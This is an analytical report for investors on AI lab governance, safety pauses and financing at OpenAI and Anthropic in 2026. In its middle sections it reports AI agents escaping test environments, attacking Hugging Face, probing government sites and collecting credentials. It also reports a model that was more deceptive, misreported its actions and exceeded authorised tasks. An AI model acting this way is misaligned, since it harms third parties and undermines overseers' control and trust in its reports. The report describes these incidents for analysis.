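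Shareholders almost certainly couldn't use this law to force a delay. They could sue if the board ignored the evidence or had a conflict of interest, and a court might order the board to decide again properly, but the directors could then reach the same decision. Courts have had few chances to apply section 365, so they might rule unexpectedly on a very reckless release. Shareholders' chances are even worse at an ordinary company. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's pursuit of profit was harming the rest of the economy and therefore his other investments. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because Meta's directors owed their duty to people as shareholders of Meta, not as owners of other investments.

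Public benefit status isn't permanent either. Since 2020, a Delaware company can drop it with the board's support and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, this would normally require the support of both the founders and at least one director elected by the trust, assuming no board seats were vacant. xAI, which was incorporated in Nevada, gave up its public benefit status in 2024.

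### Protection for safety, or for the founders?

Supporters of these structures can argue that shareholders would struggle to punish a lab for being careful. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' votes make it difficult for anyone to buy Anthropic against their wishes or remove directors through a shareholder vote. A fund that wanted a model released sooner could complain or sell its shares, but it couldn't replace the managers. Anthropic says it has already passed up attractive products, such as image and video generators, to use the compute for its research and safety priorities. That may have helped safety, though it would also have left more chips for making Claude more capable.

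OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is the best reason to doubt that a board's formal powers are enough to overrule investors. Its nonprofit board had the legal right to fire Altman, and did so on 17 November. He was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture investors and OpenAI's staff had all pressed for his return, and that many of the staff owned valuable equity. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that people still dispute what exactly caused the crisis, so the firing may not have been a safety decision. But the crisis showed that a board can have the votes and still lose if employees can leave and investors can stop funding the company.

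Anthropic's staff could do the same to its trust, and may also have a formal vote. During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't. His answer was reassuring for investors who feared losing a chief executive overnight, but it is less so for anyone who hopes the trustees would remove one over safety.

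One argument that these structures mainly protect founders is that the same votes can protect a reckless decision as well as a careful one. Each of Anthropic's founders had a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that seven people with so much money in the company and such similar beliefs are unlikely to restrain one another. Former employees told its columnist that it was hard to contradict the house view on existential risk. If the founders decided that racing ahead was the safest course, public shareholders couldn't stop them, and the trust might lose if employees sided with the founders.

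But founders who only wanted control could have copied Meta, where Zuckerberg can elect the whole board. Anthropic's founders elect three of the seven directors. No single founder can direct the Class F vote, and a founder who sells too many shares can no longer take part in it. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes, which weakens the argument that they are motivated by money. However, the pledge still leaves each of them with about $4 billion and gives their charities a reason to want a high share price.

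On balance, Anthropic's arrangements seem to do much more to stop investors from overruling the founders than to stop the founders from compromising safety. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power to block decisions, at least on releases, but its independence from the company is limited. Either structure gives an investor who favours caution some reassurance, as long as the people in charge are cautious too. If they aren't, the investor has little power to change the decision and would have to hope that the trustees or committee members are willing to act against close colleagues.

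## Judging a safety pause as an investor

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on new models for safety reasons in 2026, while trying to raise tens of billions of dollars. Press coverage of these pauses names no investor who objected to or approved of them. The table lists the main cases.

| Lab | What stopped | How long | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August, after it had ended |
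| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | 25 September |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced with the decision | 28 September |
| Anthropic | The initial training of a new model | More than a month | 26 October, in its prospectus |

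### OpenAI's halts in August

In mid-July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. In response, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart.

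OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to secure its research environments and monitor more of what its models were doing. It announced the halt on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it gave no start date.

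The other reason for slowing down was a new model called Astra. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra and voluntarily told the US administration, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI's investors heard about the delay before the public did.

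Some coverage made the longer hold look worse for the business than it was. The Straits Times reported that the run on hold would produce Astra, so readers could have thought the next big product was a long way off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained on 1 September that the larger runs the company had held back were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI had restarted the big run on 28 August, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September.

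OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, not including the cost of the pause.

An outsider can make a rough guess at the cost of idle chips. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million, or half a percent of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025. A pause of this kind would probably cost less, since researchers can use the chips for other work.

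Lost sales could easily cost more. OpenAI's revenue is about $10 billion a quarter. If a new model raised that by a tenth, each month of delay would mean about $330 million in lost sales, before subtracting the cost of serving those customers.

The new monitoring will cost money for as long as OpenAI keeps it. OpenAI put the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is much less than 20% of all its compute. If the monitored work takes up 30% of a lab's development compute, monitoring adds about 6% to the development bill over a year. Leaving half of all development chips idle for two weeks would waste only about 2% of the year's development compute. An investor who worries about the cost of safety should therefore examine the monitoring at least as closely as the pause.

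Sam Altman told TIME that safety was "more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He also wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported.

### The September pause and the shelved model

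OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It announced the pause on Friday 25 September, within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI also decided on the pause that day. OpenAI later counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, which puts the start at about 20 September. If that count is right, the public learned of the pause about five days after it began.

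Reports also differed on what had stopped. The Los Angeles Times described a pause in training the latest models, while The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* described a halt limited to tasks involving external tools. OpenAI's later statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, referred to reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models. None of these accounts mentions an interruption for customers, so OpenAI presumably lost little revenue immediately.

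When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and warned that it expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

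OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company was then seeking up to $30 billion from investors and wanted their commitments by 30 October. Prospective investors may well have heard about the restart privately. But anyone relying on public statements could have thought for three weeks that training of OpenAI's best models was still halted, and overestimated the cost of the pause.

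On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes didn't report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that safety always involved a trade-off.

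A lab that shelves a finished model has already paid to develop it. OpenAI gave up whatever sales GPT-6.1 might have made, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. It may also be able to reuse much of the work in a later model. The decision would have been much harder if OpenAI had had no other competitive model, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do in that situation.

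### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month so that it could first improve its protection against theft of its technology, The Indian Express reported. An investor with no interest in AI safety might well approve of such a delay, because a rival that stole the finished model could offer the same service without paying to develop it.

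Anthropic had also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training exercises. Four of its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an outside company's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access. In one case, a model collected login credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

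People who bought shares at the offer price had more than three weeks to read about the delay, because Anthropic didn't set the price until 18 November. Private investors who bought earlier in the year may have heard about it from the company or only from the prospectus. Coverage of the prospectus doesn't identify the manager or committee that made the decision, or include the cost of the delay.

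Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Not all of these customers were dangerous, but stricter enforcement would have cost Anthropic some of that revenue. This is a useful comparison for anyone who thinks safety costs a lab revenue mainly through pauses.

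### Why OpenAI put off its listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). By mid-September, Altman had ruled out listing that year. He told Fortune that it would be "ill-advised" and that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment and on how the industry and governments could work together.

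OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait. According to Business Today, The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027. Markets were volatile then, and shares in SpaceX had fallen sharply after a rapid rise. That report came before the Hugging Face attack and before OpenAI decided that Astra might be dangerous, so those events can't have been why OpenAI first considered waiting, though they could still have been decisive.

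OpenAI could also raise money privately. Within days of Altman's statement, investors had reportedly offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). A private round let OpenAI raise money without publishing accounts that would show large losses. Around the end of September, Altman said he wanted to "get our feet under us" before listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). That could refer to safety, the finances or both.

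A later listing makes it easier to pause in one respect. OpenAI expects to stop training again, and while it is private, its managers don't have to explain each halt to the stock market or see the share price fall the same day. But they still depend on a few large investors for their next funding round. Those investors must also wait longer to sell their shares easily, so a fund that wanted its money back in 2026 would have had reason to dislike the decision to delay the listing, whatever Altman's motive.

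### What Anthropic tells investors about pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic has made several statements about pacing that are hard to reconcile.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training, Axios reported. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if a careful developer pauses while less careful rivals carry on, the rivals may end up with the most powerful models, and the world could be less safe than if the careful developer had kept going.

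In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman publicly agreed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic committed in its October prospectus to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but said it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities unilaterally. Anthropic also told investors that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position.

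On listing day, Amodei promised to pace AI systems and set no condition about what rivals do. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

All of these statements allow Anthropic to accept some delay for safety, and the postponed training run is evidence that it will. The statements are also consistent with each other if Anthropic means that it will hold back a particular model until it can secure and control that model, but won't slow its research in general unless others do the same. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be partly legal caution, since Anthropic's lawyers would have avoided promises the company might not keep.

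The statements conflict if safety work on a model drags on while rivals pull ahead, for example if Anthropic still can't show that its next model will stay under human control and a competitor is about to release a better one. Amodei's pledge requires Anthropic to wait for as long as it takes. The reasoning behind the February policy could support continuing, because a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. The prospectus gives investors a financial reason to want Anthropic to continue too. An investor should ask Anthropic's directors which of these would take priority, since the pledge is the most recent but staff would presumably consult the policy.

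OpenAI's stated position in August was simpler. Altman favoured coordination but said OpenAI would act alone until coordination was in place. Within six weeks the company had paused again and shelved a model, though its halts were short. Neither company has had to choose publicly between a long pause and losing its place among the leading labs.

### Did investors mark the labs down?

OpenAI was worth more to investors after its pauses than before them. The table gives the reported valuations.

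| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What the figure was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | $852 billion | Completed round, including the new money |
| 16 September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' reported offer |
| 16 September | $1.5 trillion | What OpenAI reportedly thought it was worth |
| 1 October | $1.4 trillion | Reported target |
| 23 October | $1.25 trillion | Reduced target |
| November | $1.25 trillion | Price at which the round began to close |

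The valuation before new money in November was about 47% above the valuation including new money in March. This is the right comparison for measuring how much earlier investors gained.

The measured effect of the September pause depends on the starting point. OpenAI's own target fell 17% between 16 September and late October, from $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion, but the final price was 4% higher than investors had reportedly offered before the pause. Sellers usually start high and buyers low, so both changes may just be the result of bargaining.

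Reports gave other reasons for the price cut. *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026) cites a Financial Times account in which some investors were tired of putting money into AI companies and others wanted to see how Anthropic priced its shares first. Technology shares were also falling that week. *OpenAI shifts valuation to $1.25 trillion as funding talks near final stage* (Ghaffary and Torrence, 2026) linked the fall to mixed results from Meta and Tesla and to worries about spending on AI.

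The price may also have depended on other terms of the deal. Funds from the United Arab Emirates were in talks to help lead the round, and the deal could have given OpenAI first refusal on new computing capacity there. An investor that expects to gain from those terms might pay more for the shares than one that only wants a return. Investors can also hold back without arguing about the price, and the round had raised only about half its target by mid-November.

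Anthropic's shares are even weaker evidence about pauses. In October it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, fully diluted, and the first trades valued it at around $2 trillion, a 34% rise. A first-day jump mostly means that the company and its banks set the price lower than the market would pay. The rise can't have been a reaction to the delayed training run, which investors already knew about when Anthropic set the offer price, or to Amodei's pledge, because Anthropic shared his message after trading had begun.

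Excluding the new money, the offer price was roughly 40% above what private investors had paid in May. OpenAI's price rose by a similar amount over an overlapping period. Both companies' sales were growing fast and many investors wanted AI shares, which could explain most of the increase with or without any pauses.

With a listed company, an investor can try to separate the effect of an announcement from the movement of the market:

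estimated effect = *R* − *b* × *M*

Here *R* is the percentage change in the share price around the announcement, *M* is the percentage change in a market index over the same days, and *b* is the percentage the shares usually move when the index moves by 1%. Suppose Anthropic announces a pause and its shares fall by 5% while technology shares fall by 2%. If *b* is 1.5, the market accounts for 3 percentage points of the fall, and the other 2 reflect the announcement and any other company news that day.

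This method doesn't work for OpenAI, which has no daily share price, or for Anthropic's disclosed delays, which all came before its shares began trading. Anthropic's share price has since moved so much that a few weeks of data would give a poor estimate of *b*.

Even a good measurement of the price change wouldn't isolate the cost of a safety pause, because a lab can't announce one without revealing something about the model. When OpenAI said that Astra might be too good at hacking, investors learned both that its release could be late and that OpenAI had built something extremely capable. The price could rise if the good news outweighed the cost of the delay. When a pause follows an accident, investors also learn that the lab's safeguards failed and that regulators or victims might take action, so the price could fall by much more than the cost of the pause.

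Customers' reactions to a pause may matter as much as investors'. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported in the autumn that some startups were uneasy about the labs' talk of slowing down, and that the effect of this talk on the labs' share offerings was unclear. A startup that has built its product on the expectation of better models could switch to a lab that hasn't promised to slow down. If many did, the first lab's revenue would soon fall, which would give investors a much better reason to lower its valuation than the pause itself.

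### Questions to ask about a pause

"We have paused training" can refer to one run or to nearly all work on a lab's best models. An investor should ask which models and stages have stopped, whether staff can still use the models for research, and what the lab is using its chips for in the meantime. In August, OpenAI held back its largest training run but continued smaller ones. Since experiments probably use most of a lab's development compute, pausing one big run may hardly slow research. That would please an investor who worries about costs, but not one who wants slower development. Outsiders can only partly check the lab's answers, but vague answers are a bad sign.

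An investor should also ask what has to happen before work restarts, and whether the lab wrote this down in advance. "When we are confident" is a hard test for anyone else to apply. OpenAI could have used its own measurements to set a more exact one. In tests modelled on the July attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI published those results in September but hadn't announced a pass mark in August. Written thresholds can also be vague. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports one expert's view that the models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet the Critical standard. The standard's wording leaves room for argument, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about it.

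The lab should be able to give separate figures for the cost of idle chips, delayed sales and any permanent safeguards. It should also say which bills it would still have to pay during a pause. Anthropic, for example, would still owe its suppliers minimum payments, so a pause would save it little. An investor should compare these costs with the likely cost of carrying on. Since July, OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of them could sue or stop doing business with it, and another serious incident could lead a government to impose a longer pause than the one the lab had avoided.

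Finally, an investor needs to know who can start a pause and who can end it, because they may not be the same people. Under OpenAI's August rules, when its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Senior managers presumably decide on larger halts. A spokesperson said the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the July attack, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee approved either restart.

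Responsibility below the board is also a little unclear. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). An investor could ask whether Jain can keep a run on hold when the managers responsible for the release date want to restart it, and who would hear an appeal.

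## Attaching conditions to money and chips

An investor who wants a say in when a lab pauses has the most leverage before handing over the money, because it can still make payment depend on something else happening first. Some of the largest investments in OpenAI and Anthropic came with such conditions. The published conditions concern restructurings, share listings and business agreements rather than safety.

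### How a condition works

Investors who promise a very large sum often pay it in instalments, called tranches. The contract specifies the event that makes a tranche payable, known as the trigger, and usually a deadline. It also sets out what happens if the trigger never occurs or one side refuses to meet its obligations.

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including up to $10 billion from other investors. It planned to pay $10 billion in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the next payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, and $10 billion otherwise. Missing the deadline would therefore have reduced OpenAI's funding by up to $20 billion, though OpenAI would also have sold fewer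 shares.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its own investment on 26 December and that the other investors contributed $11 billion. The deadline may also have given OpenAI a strong reason to accept the safety terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California wanted, because $20 billion was at stake.

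A funding condition pushes a lab to move faster if the lab can meet it by building better models, selling more or installing more chips. If $10 billion depends on a model reaching some level of skill, a month spent on safety work delays the money. The pressure grows as the deadline approaches, because a one-month pause matters little two years ahead but could make the lab lose the whole tranche in the final month.

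A listing trigger affects development less directly, but managers preparing to sell shares want strong sales figures, so they may be reluctant to hold back a new model. A tranche due on a fixed date puts the least pressure on a lab, because the lab can stop a training run and still collect the money.

To slow a lab down, an investor would need to set a condition that the lab can meet only by waiting or doing safety work. For example, the lab might have to get an outside evaluator's approval for a model, prove that it can protect the model from theft, or keep its development compute under a limit.

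### The February 2026 package for OpenAI

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised OpenAI $110 billion in February 2026, according to GeekWire. Amazon's $50 billion had the most elaborate conditions. Amazon had to pay $15 billion on 31 March, and the terms for the other $35 billion are in a signed letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that companies listed in the US file about major events.

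Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time. It would have to buy them all if OpenAI listed in the US or if a milestone, which Amazon blacked out in the published letter, was met. After notice of the milestone, Amazon would have five business days to pay. Its obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended. If either side broke its promise, the other could ask a court to enforce it, and the letter capped damages at the amount still unpaid.

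Two days before the signing, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that the milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. Sam Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and GeekWire took this as a sign that the report was wrong. But his remark rules out only a deal that ends when OpenAI reaches AGI, and Amazon's deal could still have paid out at that point.

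Amazon finished paying by 31 July 2026, although OpenAI hadn't gone public. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after that, but doesn't explain why. The first of those payments was probably voluntary, because the milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the shares at once unless the law allowed only part of the purchase. Amazon also had a good reason to buy early, because the letter had fixed the price in February at about $688 a share. At November's valuation, the shares it bought for $35 billion were worth about $51 billion.

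SoftBank's $30 billion came with simpler terms. *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (SoftBank, 2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions". SoftBank (2026) reported paying the second of three $10 billion tranches on 1 July, with the third due on 1 October or sooner if OpenAI listed. OpenAI paused training in late September, but the published terms gave SoftBank no right to withhold the third tranche because of the pause.

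SoftBank borrowed the $10 billion it invested in OpenAI in July. It had arranged a $40 billion loan facility mainly for this investment (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). Banks that never dealt with OpenAI could therefore affect its funding if they lost confidence in SoftBank.

Reuters reported that Nvidia also planned to pay $30 billion in three instalments, but any conditions on those payments aren't public. Under the terms that are public, a milestone or listing could trigger payment of $35 billion, just under a third of the package.

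More of the money may have depended on compute purchases. On the day Amazon signed the letter, OpenAI agreed to expand an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, and to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. The letter also has two blacked-out conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon could have withheld the $35 billion if OpenAI fell behind on its orders.

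### Suppliers' money in Anthropic's listing

The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in November had agreed to pay only if the public offering went ahead. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) describes this condition from Anthropic's prospectus. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, and AMD bought $2.5 billion. Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron each bought $1 billion, and an arm of TSMC bought $500 million.

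Some of this had already been committed. Google's purchase reduced what it still owed Anthropic under an earlier funding agreement, and AMD's purchase counted towards an earlier promise, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Without those two purchases, the total is $13.5 billion.

The condition gave Anthropic a reason to complete the listing. Once the sale closed, Anthropic had the money, and the condition gave the suppliers no further control over how Anthropic uses its compute. No reported term of the placement requires Anthropic to train or delay a model.

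### How Microsoft lost its hold on OpenAI's compute

Microsoft once had more control over OpenAI's pace than an investor gets by releasing money in tranches. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested $1 billion in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). A lab with one supplier can train only as fast as that supplier builds data centres, so Microsoft could have slowed OpenAI by building fewer of them, even without a vote on OpenAI's board.

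By 2025 Microsoft's control over OpenAI's new computing capacity had narrowed to a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft compute contracts first, but could buy elsewhere if Microsoft declined. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services.

Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host some of OpenAI's models for customers. OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud therefore led to new negotiations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies announced these terms in April 2026:

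- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, but has to launch them on Azure first.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a 20% share of revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap.
- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft's access no longer ends if OpenAI reaches AGI.

Under the old AGI clause, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. This gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, a financial reason to hope that AGI would come late, or at least that OpenAI wouldn't declare it early. Microsoft lost that reason for caution when it gave up exclusivity in return for having the clause removed.

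Microsoft will probably also learn less about OpenAI's research. OpenAI told The Irish Times that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products.

The April contract appears to be the current one. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described the partnership as revised "again", but the main change it reported, the end of exclusive access, was already in the April terms. Microsoft remains one of OpenAI's biggest suppliers and can still negotiate over price and delivery dates, but it can no longer stop OpenAI from buying compute elsewhere.

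### When an investor's money comes back as sales

Investors use the term "circular finance" for a loop in which a supplier invests in a lab and the lab spends the money with the supplier. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost the company $4 billion to make. The company gets its $10 billion back and reports it as sales, with a gross profit of $6 billion. It also owns $10 billion of the lab's shares, which cost it only $4 billion in cash. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless, but the company has already reported the sales.

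Some of these sales are very large. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). At the end of that year, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of those sales. Microsoft didn't disclose its profit on them.

Suppliers can also report a profit when their shares in a lab rise in value. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly related to its investments (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*).

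Critics worry that suppliers are creating artificial demand for their own chips (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). The loop can speed up development because it gives labs chips before customers' payments could cover them. It can also weaken scrutiny, because the chip company in the example earns its $6 billion even if half the chips sit idle, whereas a venture fund loses money if a lab buys chips it doesn't need. The supplier's investment may also mislead other investors, who might treat the price it paid for shares as an independent judgment of the lab's value when it was partly paying for orders.

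Defenders usually reply that this is ordinary vendor finance, like carmakers lending to car buyers or aircraft manufacturers helping airlines pay for planes. They add that the supplier knows what its equipment is worth and that customers use the chips for real work.

The loop also pays for only part of what labs buy. Amazon's $50 billion investment is about 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI agreed to spend with Amazon's cloud business, so OpenAI has to find the other $88 billion from customers or other investors. Nvidia's planned $30 billion investment is only about 5% of its potential sales of computing for OpenAI, which Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* puts at roughly $600 billion through 2030.

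Vendor finance can go badly wrong, though. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost a lot of money when many of those customers failed.

The reply is mostly right about demand, but it doesn't address the problem of scrutiny, which may be worse when the supplier's stake is small. Broadcom bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. In October, banks and investors had announced a separate $63 billion arrangement to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Exame. A Broadcom executive who thought Anthropic was moving too fast would have to weigh a $1 billion stake against tens of billions in sales.

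### Guarantees for data centres

A supplier can also help a lab get compute by guaranteeing the lab's rent or the value of its data centre. Lenders who finance the building may not trust a company that loses as much money as OpenAI does to pay its rent, and so charge more or refuse to lend. A guarantee from a rich supplier reassures them.

Nvidia signed the largest known guarantee of this kind in August 2026. It covers OpenAI's leases at an Ohio campus being built by SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by SoftBank. Nvidia's total liability is capped at $105 billion, according to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026). If OpenAI stops paying, SB Energy looks first for another tenant, then for a buyer. Suppose the guaranteed minimum for one lease is $20 billion and the building sells for $14 billion. Nvidia would pay the remaining $6 billion and OpenAI would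 have to reimburse it, but Nvidia might recover very little if OpenAI had stopped paying because it was insolvent.

Nvidia's guarantees take effect as the buildings go into service, between 2028 and 2030. They can last 20 years, but end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. Accounts differ slightly on what the guarantees cover. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* cites people familiar with the deal, who said Nvidia was backing the value of the site and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia also mentions defined portions of the lease and power payments.

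In return, OpenAI has to use Nvidia's systems at the supported part of the site, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that this shuts AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus OpenAI has planned. OpenAI can still decide whether to use the chips to train models or serve customers.

The State of AI reported that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asked whether the arrangement was circular finance, he answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." OpenAI does plan to pay, but lenders wanted the guarantee in case it can't.

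In July, Nvidia was reportedly considering a much larger guarantee of about $250 billion, as well as financing for another $350 billion of chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Nvidia's shares fell 5% after the first reports. Hindustan Times reported that the companies then reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns about Nvidia's risk. This is good evidence that outside shareholders can change how a lab's compute is financed. However, they were Nvidia's shareholders and were worried about Nvidia, and OpenAI still got its lease for the whole campus.

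Several other arrangements have been announced or reported, some of them in Smalera's August account of OpenAI's commitments.

| Support | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio leases | Signed in August 2026 |
| Nvidia's support for another 3.8 gigawatts at the same site | An option that Nvidia doesn't have to use |
| Nvidia's financing of up to $350 billion of chips for OpenAI | Reported talks only |
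| Nvidia's offer to rent unused chips from some cloud companies in return for a share of their revenue | Announced in July 2026 |
| Nvidia's backing for $860 million of a partner's lease payments | Reported |
| Google's guarantee of lease payments for the cloud company Fluidstack | Reported as in place |
| Blackstone's loan package linked to Anthropic's purchases of Google chips | Reported pitch to investors |

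Lenders can protect themselves by taking the chips as security. A separate company reportedly borrowed about $12.5 billion to buy chips for Colossus 2, one of xAI's data centres, and leases them to xAI. If the company doesn't repay the loans, the lenders can reportedly claim the chips. Losing them could slow xAI's development quite suddenly, but the lenders' claim depends on a missed payment, so a dangerous model wouldn't give them the right to take the chips.

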